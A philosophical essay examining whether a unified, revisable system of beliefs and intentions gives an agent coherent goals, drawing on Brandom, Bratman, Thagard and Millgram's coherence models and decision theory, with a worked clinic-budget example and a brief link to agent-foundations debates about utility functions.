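# Whether unified practical commitments give an agent coherent goals

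## The question and its terms

Practical reason is the capacity to decide, by reflection, what to do. Philosophers who study it have long wondered what makes a person's many actions the actions of one rational agent. Some answer that a rational agent acts from a unified system of beliefs, intentions and norms, keeps that system consistent, and changes it when there is reason to. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, a rational agent is instead one whose preferences among the available options are regular enough for numbers to represent how much the agent wants each outcome.

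Unified practical commitments may not give an agent coherent goals. A woman might have thought hard about how to live, have plans that fit together, and be able to give reasons for nearly everything she does. Yet she may have no answer when asked whether a year spent caring for her father matters more than finishing the book she has worked on for a decade, and more thought may not produce one. If anyone acts on a single considered outlook, she does. It is harder to say whether she has coherent goals, partly because people use the phrase to mean several different things.

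### Belief, intention, end, preference, commitment

A belief is supposed to fit the world. If a man believes that the grocer opens on Wednesdays and then learns that it is shut that day, he should drop the belief. Suppose he also intends to go shopping on Wednesday, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* uses to show how intentions differ from beliefs. On Monday he knows that he has not been shopping, but that is no reason to give up the intention. When Wednesday comes, he makes the world match the intention by going.

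An intention is also more than the strongest desire of the moment. On Wednesday morning the man may want to stay in bed more than anything else and still intend to go. The philosopher Michael Bratman stressed that intention involves commitment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes. On his view, people treat their earlier plans as fixed unless something comes up, rather than working out at every moment what would be best.

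The man's end is to have food in the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that philosophers sometimes use "end" for an action and sometimes for a state of affairs. Here the word covers both. An end is a state or activity that an agent is committed to achieving or maintaining, and "goal" is the everyday word for the same thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent. It is comparative because it compares one item with another, as when someone prefers the grocer to the supermarket, whereas "good" and "desired" can apply to one item alone.

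Finally, he has told his neighbour that he will bring back milk. This is a practical commitment, because he has bound himself to do something and owes her an explanation if he comes home without the milk. Intentions, policies and accepted norms are also practical commitments. A belief is a theoretical commitment, a claim that a person holds true and must answer for. The American philosopher Robert Brandom treats both judgements and actions as undertakings that make a person responsible for fitting them into a whole.

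A promise to buy milk does not settle how much the milk matters compared with getting home in time for dinner. A commitment binds a person to one thing without ranking it against another, as a preference does. Much of the difficulty discussed below comes from this difference.

### A clinic with one purchase to make

The director of a small clinic has three practical commitments. She is committed to treating as many patients as is safe, to keeping her promises to the staff, and to keeping the clinic solvent. This year's budget has room for one large item, and she has three options:

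- **N**: hire the second nurse she has promised the staff.
- **N-minus**: hire the same nurse on the same terms, but waste 500 dollars along the way, say on a fee that buys nothing.
- **S**: buy a scanner, which would let the clinic treat some patients it now sends elsewhere.

The director set no date when she made the promise, so buying the scanner would delay hiring the nurse without breaking her promise. The clinic stays solvent whichever option she chooses.

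She prefers N to N-minus, since N is the same nurse with 500 dollars more in the bank. But her commitments don't rank either option against S, because they include no rate of exchange between keeping a promise sooner and treating more patients on the premises.

She has a preferential gap between N and S, which means that she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. The wasted 500 dollars shows that they aren't equally good to her. If they were, she would prefer S to N-minus, because N-minus is worse than N, but she doesn't. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* illustrates the same test with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who cannot choose between them may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. If the choice were between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one would settle it.

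Gaps in a person's ranking can have different sources. She may have a ranking but not have looked closely enough to find it. She may be able to settle the comparison in several ways, with nothing yet determining which. Or she may be unable to settle it at all, because the considerations cannot be measured on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The clinic director has the figures and has thought about them, so ignorance does not explain the director's gap.

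### Three senses of "coherent goals"

In the least demanding sense, an agent's goals are coherent if they are compatible, meaning that she can achieve them all if her beliefs are true. Suppose the director believes that she can buy the scanner now, hire the nurse next year and stay solvent throughout. If she is right, she can carry out the plan without giving up any of her ends. Her ends would be incompatible if she had promised to hire the nurse this year, the safety rules also required a scanner this year, and she had money for only one of them.

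Compatibility concerns all of an agent's ends together, so a fit between two attitudes is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who desires health above everything but intends, out of habit, to smoke, and believes that he must light up to do so. If he forms the intention to light up, it coheres with his intention to smoke, but neither intention coheres with his desire for health.

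A preference ordering requires more, because it must compare options and rank them without cycles. A director who preferred the nurse to the scanner, the scanner to a new boiler, and the boiler to the nurse would have a cycle, so her preferences could not be listed from best to worst. An ordering is complete if it compares every pair of options. The clinic director's preferences among N, N-minus and S contain no cycle but are incomplete.

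Writers differ on whether coherence includes completeness. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences of large language models, uses "coherent preferences" to mean preferences that are both complete and transitive. Preferences are transitive if whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The director's preferences don't meet that standard, but they are coherent if coherence requires only the absence of cycles.

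If an agent's ordering of a handful of options is complete, numbers can represent it, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

In the most demanding sense, an agent has coherent goals if some utility function fits her preferences, so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If her preferences satisfy the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down in the 1940s, then some utility function fits them.

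Suppose, for illustration, that the clinic may fail to find a technician, in which case the scanner will sit idle. Let a more decided director assign 100 to a working scanner, 60 to the nurse and 0 to an idle scanner, and let *p* be the probability of finding a technician. Then:

- expected utility of buying the scanner = 100*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 100*p*
- expected utility of hiring the nurse = 60

She prefers the scanner if *p* is above 0.6 and the nurse if it is below. If she had assigned 90 to the nurse, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but she would switch at 0.9. Doubling all three numbers would not change her preferences. So the relative gaps between the numbers now matter, but the unit and zero point do not. An agent with preferences of this form has an exact break-even probability for every such gamble, but the director in the running example has given no sign of having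 one.

Preferences that maximise expected utility over all such gambles already form a complete ordering. A complete ordering does not guarantee compatible ends, because a person could rank every option and still, through confusion, intend two things that cannot both be done. Compatibility of ends is the weakest sense of coherence because it involves no comparison between them.

Philosophers who start from the harmony of a person's ends often arrive at expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, if practical reason is concerned with all of an agent's ends together, its task seems to be to find the action that best advances the whole set, which decision theory identifies as the one with the highest expected utility. But calling an action "best" assumes a ranking that the ends may not supply. Many ends are also vague. People want to succeed in their careers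 and be loyal to their friends without knowing quite what either requires, and until they make such ends more definite, there is little to rank.

None of the three senses implies that the goals are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what would make an agent's attitudes cohere from what the agent has reason to do. It gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war. His attitudes fit together well because he knows which button will start the war and intends to press it.

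### Stability, and utility functions without goals

Whether an agent's goals are coherent is a separate question from whether they stay the same over time. A person could have a complete ordering on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, while another could keep the same two incompatible ends for forty years. Theories of maximising also differ on which preferences count. On the more common interpretation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rational act is the one that best serves the agent's preferences at the time of deliberation. On a rival interpretation, all of the agent's anticipated preferences count, so it can be rational to frustrate a present desire for the sake of a later one.

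Having a goal seems to require some persistence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents a goal as an arbitrary choice between something and its negation, and argues that a system needs a lasting state to keep track of the choice. But a lasting goal need not be permanent, since people pursue goals for decades and also revise them.

A utility function can fit an agent's behaviour without describing anything worth calling a goal. If a creature only lies on the ground and twitches, an observer can write down a utility function that rates exactly that history of twitches above every other history, and the creature then counts as maximising it. An observer can do the same for any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which credits the point to the researcher Rohin Shah, concludes that coherence in the expected-utility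 sense does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

Economists face a version of this problem when they infer preferences from choices alone. Almost anything a person does then counts as maximising, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a requirement is not a standard if nobody could fail to meet it.

Katja Grace, the AI Impacts page's main author, thinks a looser connection still holds. An agent that starts with ordinary preferences and makes them more consistent will usually waste less effort working against itself, as a company would if it stopped rotating through three chief executives with different plans. It will also tend to look more goal-directed. This is plausible, but it is a claim about tendencies, and it assumes the agent already has ordinary preferences.

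Even defenders of expected utility deny that utility is an extra thing to want. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky points out that someone who trades apples for oranges at a steady rate wants fruit, and that "utility" is only a convenient unit for comparing the value of both. Likewise, if an accountant found a utility function that fit the clinic's purchases, it would not be a fourth end underlying the director's three.

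### Why agent foundations needs an answer

Arguments in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically, often begin by giving the agent a utility function. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), sets out two standard models of an agent. In the one from economics, the agent's goals "live in its utility function". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) supposes that an agent's utility function is drawn from some probability distribution, and works out which options the agent would then prefer. Yudkowsky offers a reason for starting with a utility function. If a hospital administrator with a fixed budget saves as many lives as possible, his spending must look as though he puts a consistent price on a life, since otherwise he could save more by moving the same money around. Yudkowsky extends the reasoning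 to agents who care about several things at once, and holds that an agent without consistent trade-offs will needlessly lose some of what it wants. Thornley replies that no theorem establishes this for agents in general. The clinic director is a small test case for the dispute, since she has several ends and no rate of exchange among them. If the unity of her commitments would force such a rate on her, conclusions about utility maximisers apply to any agent as unified as she is; otherwise, they need a further premise before they apply to her.

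## What makes commitments a single revisable system

The clinic director believes that scanners are expensive to run, intends to keep the clinic solvent, and has promised her staff a nurse. Unity requires more than that all three belong to the same woman, since she could also have a headache and a tune in her mind that have nothing to do with each other. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant proposed a closer connection, in which judgements belong to one mind because that mind has the task of fitting them together.

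### Kant's idea and Brandom's extension of it

Kant called this the unity of apperception (roughly, the awareness of one's thoughts as one's own). Robert Brandom reconstructs the reasoning behind it in the lectures *Animating Ideas of Idealism*. Earlier logicians thought that judging meant joining two concepts, such as "boiler" and "broken". But a person who says "if the boiler is broken, we'll close early" joins those concepts without judging that the boiler is broken. Forming a thought is therefore different from endorsing it, and Kant needed an account of endorsement. In Brandom's reading, to endorse a thought is to take responsibility for it.

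Someone who makes a judgement is responsible for integrating it with all the others they have made. If a woman judges that an animal is a fox, she can't be entitled to judge that it is also a rabbit, but her judgement puts no such limit on the man next to her. The "I" in "I think" marks whose judgement it is, and so which other judgements it has to fit.

Brandom extends the idea to action. Someone who has committed to driving a friend to the airport tomorrow morning can't be entitled to a plan to sleep in, though his flatmate can. Likewise, if the director plans to close on Friday for training and her deputy plans to see patients that day, they have a conflict to resolve between them. If the director has made both plans, her own commitments conflict and she has to resolve them.

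Brandom admits to "ruthlessly ignoring" much that mattered to Kant, so the theory is better judged as Brandom's own. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom (1998) explains that an intention resembles a claim more than a promise. A person makes a promise to somebody, but she can hold an intention without owing it to anyone and can drop it more or less without penalty. The director can drop her intention to keep the clinic solvent in this way, but not her promise of a nurse. While either is in force, though, it affects what else she can undertake.

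### Three responsibilities

Brandom divides the work of integration into critical, ampliative and justificatory responsibilities.

The critical responsibility is to get rid of incompatible commitments. Commitments can be incompatible without formally contradicting each other. The claim that Pittsburgh is west of New York City is incompatible with the claim that Pittsburgh is a prime number, and anyone who understands the words can see why. When two commitments are incompatible, each is a reason to give up the other. A person who holds both has to give up at least one, but the incompatibility doesn't determine which.

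The ampliative responsibility is to draw consequences. Suppose the director believes that her only technician retires in June and that nobody else may operate a scanner. Then she is committed to the claim that the clinic couldn't run a scanner in July, whether or not she has put the two beliefs together. Brandom says that someone who draws out all such consequences is aiming at a "complete" set of commitments, which is different from a complete preference ordering.

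The justificatory responsibility is to be ready to give reasons. Brandom says a person is *entitled* to a commitment when she has adequate reasons for it. She must be able to offer those reasons, but she need not have thought of them beforehand. People often have commitments without entitlement, as when someone believes on a hunch that prices will fall. Nor does a person have to defend all her commitments at once. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the book behind the 1998 paper, many commitments stand by default until somebody raises a good challenge.

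These responsibilities may be too easy to meet. A man who dropped every intention as soon as it became awkward would never have incompatible intentions for long, and Brandom's rule that people can change their minds without penalty seems to allow this. Graves (2020), in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, argues that the task of self-integration, on which both Brandom and Christine Korsgaard rely, is not enough on its own for their accounts of normativity. The man's case gives some support to this criticism, because his fault, if he has one, is giving up intentions without good reason, and a demand for consistency alone doesn't forbid that.

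### How a belief leads to an action

According to a tradition that goes back to David Hume, a belief leads to action only with the help of a desire. Brandom begins with beliefs and intentions instead, and explains desire later.

Suppose a woman sees rain through the window. She has learned to respond to rain by believing that it is raining, and from that belief she concludes, "I shall open my umbrella." In Brandom's usage, "shall" expresses a commitment to act, whereas "I will open my umbrella" would only be a prediction. She reliably does what she acknowledges a commitment to do, so she opens the umbrella when she steps outside. Only the step from the belief to the intention is an inference, since perception produces the belief and the intention produces the action.

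The final step can fail, and Brandom uses this failure to explain weakness of will. A man lying in bed who says "I should get up" is ascribing a commitment to himself, as he might ascribe one to his brother. Unless he also concludes "I shall get up", he may well stay in bed.

Brandom holds that the woman can reason from rain to opening an umbrella without a hidden premise. A follower of Hume will object that rain gives her no reason to open it unless she wants to stay dry. Brandom replies that extra information can spoil almost any ordinary inference. A dry, well-made match will light if struck, but not in a very strong electromagnetic field. It will light if it is also inside a Faraday cage, which screens out the field, unless the room has no oxygen. Nobody could list in advance everything that has to be absent, so it is a mistake to treat each absence as an unstated premise. A wish to sing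 and dance in the rain like Gene Kelly would spoil the umbrella inference in the same way, but that doesn't mean everyone who opens an umbrella has reasoned from the opposite wish.

Brandom then compares three pieces of reasoning:

- **The umbrella.** Only an open umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open mine. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for a person will also accept that she should stand under an awning, or stay in the car, if that were the only way for her to keep dry. The pattern holds for people who prefer being dry, and on Brandom's view the word "prefer" simply makes the pattern explicit.
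- **The necktie.** I work at a bank and am on my way there, so I shall put on a necktie. This holds for anyone with the job, whatever he wants, and even if he hasn't realised that his job gives him this reason.
- **The gossip.** Passing on this story would hurt someone and do no good, so I shall keep it to myself. Whoever endorses this reasoning takes it to be good for everybody, regardless of their wishes or their jobs.

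Only the umbrella case starts from something like a desire. A Humean can still say that the bank employee wears the tie because he wants to keep his job, and this is surely true of many bank employees. Brandom's argument doesn't refute the Humean, but it removes one reason for thinking that this explanation must be true of all of them. As in the necktie case, the director's promise gives her a reason to hire a nurse however she now feels about nurses. A list of her practical commitments is therefore not necessarily a list of what she wants, and treating them as desires of various strengths is a substantial assumption.

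### What other people need not share

If the director correctly believes that the technician retires in June, a colleague who believes otherwise is mistaken and ought to change their mind. But if she has decided to learn Portuguese by June, her colleague can decline to learn it without being mistaken. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom treats this as an asymmetry between belief and action. *On the Asymmetry between Practical and Doxastic Discursive Commitments* (2014), a blog post on the passage, includes the heading "Desire makes the good relative as truth is not."

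Some practical commitments aren't optional, despite the asymmetry. The gossip pattern applies to everybody, and the necktie pattern to everybody with a certain job. But many practical commitments depend on what a person prefers or has taken on, and other people have no duty to share those. Two directors could agree on every fact, be equally careful about consistency and reasons, and still run their clinics for different ends. So even if unity gives each agent coherent goals, those goals may differ between agents.

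Walden (2011), in *One and the Same Reason*, rejects any sharp division between judgements about how things are and judgements about what to do. Walden argues that we need both kinds of judgement to explain why people act as they do, so both belong to a single theory whose parts depend on one another. Walden also holds that when a judgement of either kind looks wrong from another perspective, that is some reason to revise it. On this view, the second director's choice might count against the first director's.

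But Walden is discussing judgements about what one *ought* to do. When the director decides to learn Portuguese, she is not judging that everybody ought to, so her colleague has nothing to disagree with. Brandom's asymmetry still holds in cases like this. Walden's argument applies when the director claims that her plan is right for anyone in her position, as she might well claim about the scanner.

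### Unity as a state and unity as a responsibility

A person has *achieved* unity at a given moment if her commitments are all compatible, she has drawn all their consequences, and she has reasons for every one. Probably nobody has ever achieved this, but a person can still have a *standing responsibility* for unity, which means she must answer for any failure on these counts and do something about it.

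Brandom (2014), in *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism—and Back*, describes a unity of commitments that people continually create and sustain. They have to fit each new perception in with their existing commitments, and it may conflict with some of them or have new consequences when combined with others. Brandom compares the process to breathing, with new commitments coming in and old ones going out.

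Suppose the director learns that the safety inspection falls on the day she has set aside for training. On Brandom's account, she is still one agent, and she is responsible for resolving the conflict. If being one agent required her commitments to be unified already, she would stop being one agent when she learned of the conflict, which is when someone has to decide what to do.

Walden thinks that complete agreement among judgements is an ideal nobody can reach, even in principle, because reason requires us to test our judgements from more and more perspectives, and any collection of perspectives can be extended. Peter Wolfendale and Reza Negarestani also defend a form of endless revision. An unreachable ideal can still guide people, as perfect accuracy guides a clockmaker.

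A responsibility that an agent never acted on would mean very little, though, since one could ascribe it even to a rock. For Brandom, we credit someone with commitments only if reasons can make sense of most of what she does. A unified agent, then, answers for all her commitments together and keeps them in reasonable order most of the time. Incompatible ends would be a fault in her, but she may still have some.

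### Computing which commitments to keep

The director still needs a way to decide which commitments to keep when they don't all fit. Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram offer a procedure in *Inference to the Best Plan* (1995). They hold that people choose whole plans, and evaluate their goals along with their actions. An action coheres with a goal that it helps to achieve, and two actions cohere if they serve a goal together. Two goals or actions are incoherent with each other if one rules out the other. Some goals also have a priority of their own, for example because they meet a biological need. Judgments about what helps to achieve a goal depend on beliefs about the facts. The best plan is the one with the greatest overall coherence.

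Thagard and Millgram's program, DECO, represents each goal and action as a unit in a network. Activation flows along the links until the network settles, and the program accepts the units whose final activation is above zero. They tried it on Howard, a decision theorist with a job offer from Harvard, and gave him three basic goals of equal priority: to increase scientific understanding and to keep his family and himself happy. DECO accepted the move and gave much less support to the goal of his own comfort, which conflicted with excitement. When they made his and his family's comfort basic goals too, DECO rejected the move.

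In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) put the idea in a general mathematical form whose elements can include beliefs as well as goals and actions. The problem is to divide the elements into those the agent accepts and those she rejects. A positive constraint joins two elements that fit together, and is satisfied if she accepts both or rejects both. A negative constraint joins two that conflict, and is satisfied if she accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the best division is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

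This definition has an odd consequence, which Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in the textbook chapter *Coherence*, ask their readers to prove. If someone swapped everything she accepts with everything she rejects, her score would be the same, since every pair that matched would still match and every pair that differed would still differ. A person who believed that the moon is rock and one who believed that it is cheese could be equally coherent. One remedy, which Thagard and Verbeurgt call discriminating coherence, is to favour certain elements, such as observations, by adding points for accepting them:

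*score = total weight of satisfied constraints + total priority of accepted favoured elements*

The following version of the clinic example has five elements. Its numbers are invented, and they are for a director who is more decided than the one in the running example.

- **B**: the belief that a technician is available (priority 3, because she has evidence for it)
- **T**: the goal of scanning patients at the clinic this year (priority 2)
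- **P**: the goal of keeping the promise to the staff this year (priority 2)
- **S**: buying the scanner
- **N**: hiring the nurse

Buying the scanner fits with the goal of scanning patients (weight 4) and with the belief that there is a technician (weight 2). Hiring the nurse fits with the goal of keeping the promise this year (weight 3). The two purchases conflict (weight 5) because the budget covers only one. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide the five elements, eight for each combination of purchases. The table gives the best division in each group of eight.

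| Purchase | Accepted | Satisfied constraints | Priorities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | B, T, S | 4 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 14 | 3 + 2 = 5 | **19** |
| Nurse | B, P, N | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 17 |
| Both | B, T, P, S, N | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 16 |
| Neither | B | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 | 10 |

The director buys the scanner. She also gives up the goal of keeping the promise *this year*, because without a nurse nothing supports it, and she gains the 3 points for rejecting N and P together. Without the priorities, this division would tie at 14 with the opposite one, in which she hires the nurse, pursues P instead of T, and stops believing in the technician.

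Now suppose she learns that no technician is available, so she has to reject B. The scanner plan falls to 14, because she loses the 3 points for B and the 2 points for its fit with the scanner. The nurse plan falls only to 16, because she now satisfies the constraint between B and S by rejecting both. She hires the nurse, takes up P again and drops T. One change of belief has altered both her action and her goals, as one would expect in a revisable system.

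The result depends heavily on the numbers. With a priority of 0 for T and 3 for P, the nurse would have won at the start, by 18 to 17. Thagard and Millgram concede that people rarely know exactly how much an action will serve their goals, and they set most of Howard's values to 1. The original director has no such numbers for the nurse and the scanner, so she can't use the procedure to choose until somebody supplies them. The constraints are also soft, so a plan can violate one and still win. If the conflict over the budget had a weight of 1 instead of 5, buying both would win by 16 to 15, although the clinic couldn't pay.

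The model treats every fit as running equally in both directions, whereas Brandom thinks inferences have a direction. In his example, working at a bank is a reason to wear a necktie, but wearing a necktie doesn't get someone a job at a bank. Because the model's fits run both ways, the director's interest in the scanner adds 2 points in favour of believing that there is a technician, which is slight wishful thinking. Thagard and Millgram warn against letting goals determine what people believe, and they keep beliefs out of DECO's network.

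The best division is also hard to find in larger systems. A hundred elements can be divided in about 1.27 × 10³⁰ ways, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. They give an efficient method that guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the best possible score, but Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that a division can score well and still be the wrong answer. In the first version of the clinic case, hiring the nurse scores 17 out of a possible 19, or 89 percent, yet agrees with the best division only about the technician. An agent with thousands of commitments therefore can't count on finding the most coherent set, or even one that resembles it, which is another reason to understand unity as a responsibility.

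### Doyle's self-revising program

DECO can reject a goal, but it can't assess whether a priority was reasonable in the first place. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, Jon Doyle (1980) designed a program that could reason about such questions. He started from the idea that reasoning is a kind of action, so a program can use the same methods to decide which inferences to make as it uses to decide what else to do.

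Doyle's design represents the program's beliefs, desires, intentions, inferences and skills in one language, so that the program can reason about all of them in the same terms. Its reason maintenance system records the justifications for beliefs. The program makes decisions by weighing arguments for and against, and it can deliberate about the policies it uses to decide. One chapter covers how the program can deliberately change its beliefs, desires, intentions and values. Doyle warns of an unusually large overhead in time, space and notation. Still, the design comes closer than DECO to a system in which nothing is exempt from revision, because the program can also revise its standards for revision.

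### A fanatic, a divided accountant and a thermostat

A fanatic might organise his life around one creed. He drops every friend and habit that conflicts with it, follows its consequences further than his fellow believers do, and can justify almost anything he does by citing it. At a given moment, his commitments may look more unified than anyone else's. But when someone asks why he accepts the creed, he refuses to treat the question as a real one. He has exempted one commitment from the demand for reasons, so in practice he doesn't let his unified system be revisable. Strong conviction doesn't require this, since a person can be very sure of something and still listen. Walden warns against a picture of reason that would excuse the fanatic. If reasoning only meant checking one's attitudes against a fixed set of higher ones, someone whose attitudes all agreed would have no further question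 to face.

Suppose an accountant keeps her beliefs in separate compartments. At work she rejects any investment that promises 20 percent a year without risk, but at weekends she puts her savings into one because her cousin runs it, and she never compares the two attitudes. Her commitments are not unified. But if a colleague points out the conflict and she is embarrassed, makes excuses, or goes home to look at the paperwork, she is treating it as hers to resolve. That is enough for her to have the standing responsibility to resolve such conflicts, provided that her commitments are more consistent in most of her life. If nothing she learned at work could ever affect what she did at weekends, it would be more natural to say that she had two systems of commitments.

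A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it. Its reliable response to the temperature resembles perception as Brandom describes it, and its reliable effect on the boiler resembles action. But it lacks the reasoning that comes between the two, because it draws no consequences from the reading and has no reasons for the setting. If it has two sensors and they disagree, an engineer has to resolve the conflict.

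Brandom notes that the American pragmatists drew this line less sharply. They saw reason as continuous with the skill of animals, and found a rigid, unlearned form of it in the fly-wheel governor, a device that keeps an engine at a steady speed. The thermostat would be at the bottom of their scale. But nobody holds a thermostat responsible for making its states fit together, so it lacks unity in the sense that matters here. Yet if its setting counts as a goal at all, that goal is coherent in the weakest sense, since the thermostat has no other goal for it to conflict with.

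## Whether unity makes an agent's ends compatible

The clinic director, unlike the thermostat, has several ends, and she has limited money, so her ends could conflict. One might expect the unity of her commitments to prevent this, and there is a simple argument that it does:

1. A unified agent's actions follow from its system of commitments.
2. The system excludes commitments that the agent can't fulfil together.
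3. The agent's ends are practical commitments, so they belong to the system.
4. Therefore, the agent's ends are compatible by its own lights.

The phrase "by its own lights" allows for false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who intends to drink a gin and tonic but has mistaken a bottle of petrol for gin. If he also intends to stay well, he can't do both with that bottle. But he could if his beliefs were true, so his ends are compatible by his own lights.

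The argument includes the claim about actions because an agent might have compatible official ends but actually pursue others. The compatibility of the official ends would then matter little.

### Why plans have to fit together

Michael Bratman offers a reason for intentions, at least, to exclude one another when they conflict. His argument in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) starts from the fact that people decide in advance what to do, because they have too little time to work everything out at the moment of action and need to coordinate with other people and with themselves at later dates. Their plans are usually partial. A partial plan settles one question about the future, raises the problem of how to carry it out, and filters the possible solutions (Bratman 2017, *Rational Planning Agency*).

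If the director decides in January to open the clinic on Saturdays from May, she has to work out who will staff it and turn down some requests she might otherwise have granted, such as the receptionist's wish to work only on weekdays. Her patients can start booking, and in May she can open on Saturdays without reconsidering the decision. Bratman calls the ability to make such plans a kind of universal means, since it helps with almost any goal. The ability also helps people who find several options equally attractive and have to settle on one.

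Bratman defines two kinds of consistency for intentions, because a plan is little use for coordination if nobody could carry it out. A person's intentions are *weakly consistent* if they could all belong to one realisable plan. They are *strongly consistent*, relative to her beliefs, if she could realise the whole plan while those beliefs were true. The intentions to buy a scanner and to hire a nurse this year are weakly consistent, because a richer clinic could do both, but they aren't strongly consistent for a director who believes her budget covers only one. If all of an agent's ends are intentions, strong consistency amounts to having coherent goals in the weakest sense.

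Desires don't face the same demand. Bratman can want to play basketball and finish a paper today without being irrational, even though he knows he can't do both. If he intended to do both, he would be open to criticism.

Besides consistency, Bratman's norms include means-end coherence and stability over time. Stability requires a modest reluctance to revise plans already made. Without it, neither an agent nor anyone else could plan around her intentions.

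A person's intentions must all be consistent with one another, so if she can rationally intend each of several things, she must be able to rationally intend them all together. Bratman uses this requirement to argue against the suggestion that intending something means willing it and believing that one will probably succeed. A person can reasonably believe she will probably succeed at each of several things without believing she will probably succeed at all of them. If the director has 20 appointments this month and an independent 95 percent chance of keeping each, her chance of keeping them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

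Her calendar also raises a problem for strong consistency. She may reasonably believe that she will miss at least one appointment, and then she can't carry out her whole plan while all her beliefs are true. But it would be silly to cancel one for that reason. Sam Shpall has written about this "calendar paradox", and Bratman's later work allows for exceptions of this kind. The demand for consistency is more convincing when a person can trace a conflict to particular commitments than when she merely expects something to go wrong.

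### Means-end coherence in its wide and narrow forms

Ends often conflict only because of the means they require. The director might intend to open a vaccination room and to give the staff somewhere to rest, and not see a conflict until she notices that both plans need the only spare room. An agent who never settled on means could keep incompatible ends for years without discovering that they conflict. A demand for means-end coherence reveals such conflicts.

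The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a careful statement of the fault. Let E be an end and M a means. A person is incoherent at a given time if, at that time:

- she intends to E,
- she believes that she will E only if she now intends to M, and
- she does not intend to M.

The belief has to be this specific. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and won't fly there isn't incoherent if she thinks she could go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe she can't do so without causing pain, but she needn't intend the pain, because she will pull the tooth whether or not she intends it. And a student who intends to earn a doctorate needn't intend today to file the final paperwork, since she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz concludes that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be quite rare.

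The norm against it has two forms:

- **Narrow scope:** If you intend to E and believe that you will E only if you now intend to M, then rationality requires you to intend to M.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if you intend to E and believe that you will E only if you now intend to M, you intend to M.

The sentences look alike, but the requirement covers something different in each. On the narrow reading, a person who has the end and the belief can satisfy the norm only by intending the means. On the wide reading, the norm forbids having the end and the belief without intending the means, so she can comply by changing any of the three.

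Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If people ought to do what rationality requires, the narrow norm implies that he ought to intend the murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because a bad intention seems to create its own justification. The wide norm avoids this result because he can comply by giving up his intention to stay in power. He could also comply by persuading himself, against the evidence, that his rival is harmless, but that would be a fault in his beliefs, and a unified agent is answerable for those too.

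Consistency is also best understood as a wide-scope norm. It forbids the combination of intending A, intending B, and believing that one can't do both. A narrow-scope version would be strange because it would require anyone who intended A first to reject B, however trivial A was and however important B turned out to be. On the wide-scope version, two equally unified directors could resolve the same conflict in their plans in opposite ways.

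### Aiming at two targets that cannot both be hit

Bratman's best-known example is a video game in which the player guides a missile towards a target. He is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts he will succeed. In the next version he is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. In the last version the games are linked, and he knows it. Hitting either target earns a reward, but if he is about to hit both at the same moment, the machines shut down.

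Playing both can still be sensible. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. If he plays one game, he has a 10 percent chance of the reward. If he plays both, his chance of hitting exactly one target is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, and the chance that the machines shut down is 1 percent.

Suppose he hits target 1, just as he was trying to. Bratman says the agent hit it intentionally. If doing something intentionally always meant intending to do it, he would have intended to hit target 1. But he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he would have intended that too, while knowing he couldn't hit both. That would make him irrational, which he plainly isn't. Bratman concludes that the agent intended to hit neither target, though he was trying to hit each.

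Bratman argues that the reward doesn't justify even a little inconsistency here, because the player can maximise his chances just by trying to hit each target and gains nothing by also intending to hit each one. In Bratman's example, the player intentionally hits target 1, not just *one of the two*, since he watches target 1, corrects his aim by it, and stops when he sees that he has hit it. If he had instead fired a single gun at a pair of targets standing close together, all he would have done intentionally is hit one of the two.

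The same situation arises outside arcade games. The director might apply to two foundations, each of which refuses to fund a clinic that takes the other's money. She would be foolish to apply to only one for the sake of consistency. But she wouldn't order one set of equipment on the assumption that the first grant will arrive and a different set on the assumption that the second will. She is trying for each grant without yet building further plans on getting it, and whether she builds such plans is a good test of whether she intends to get it.

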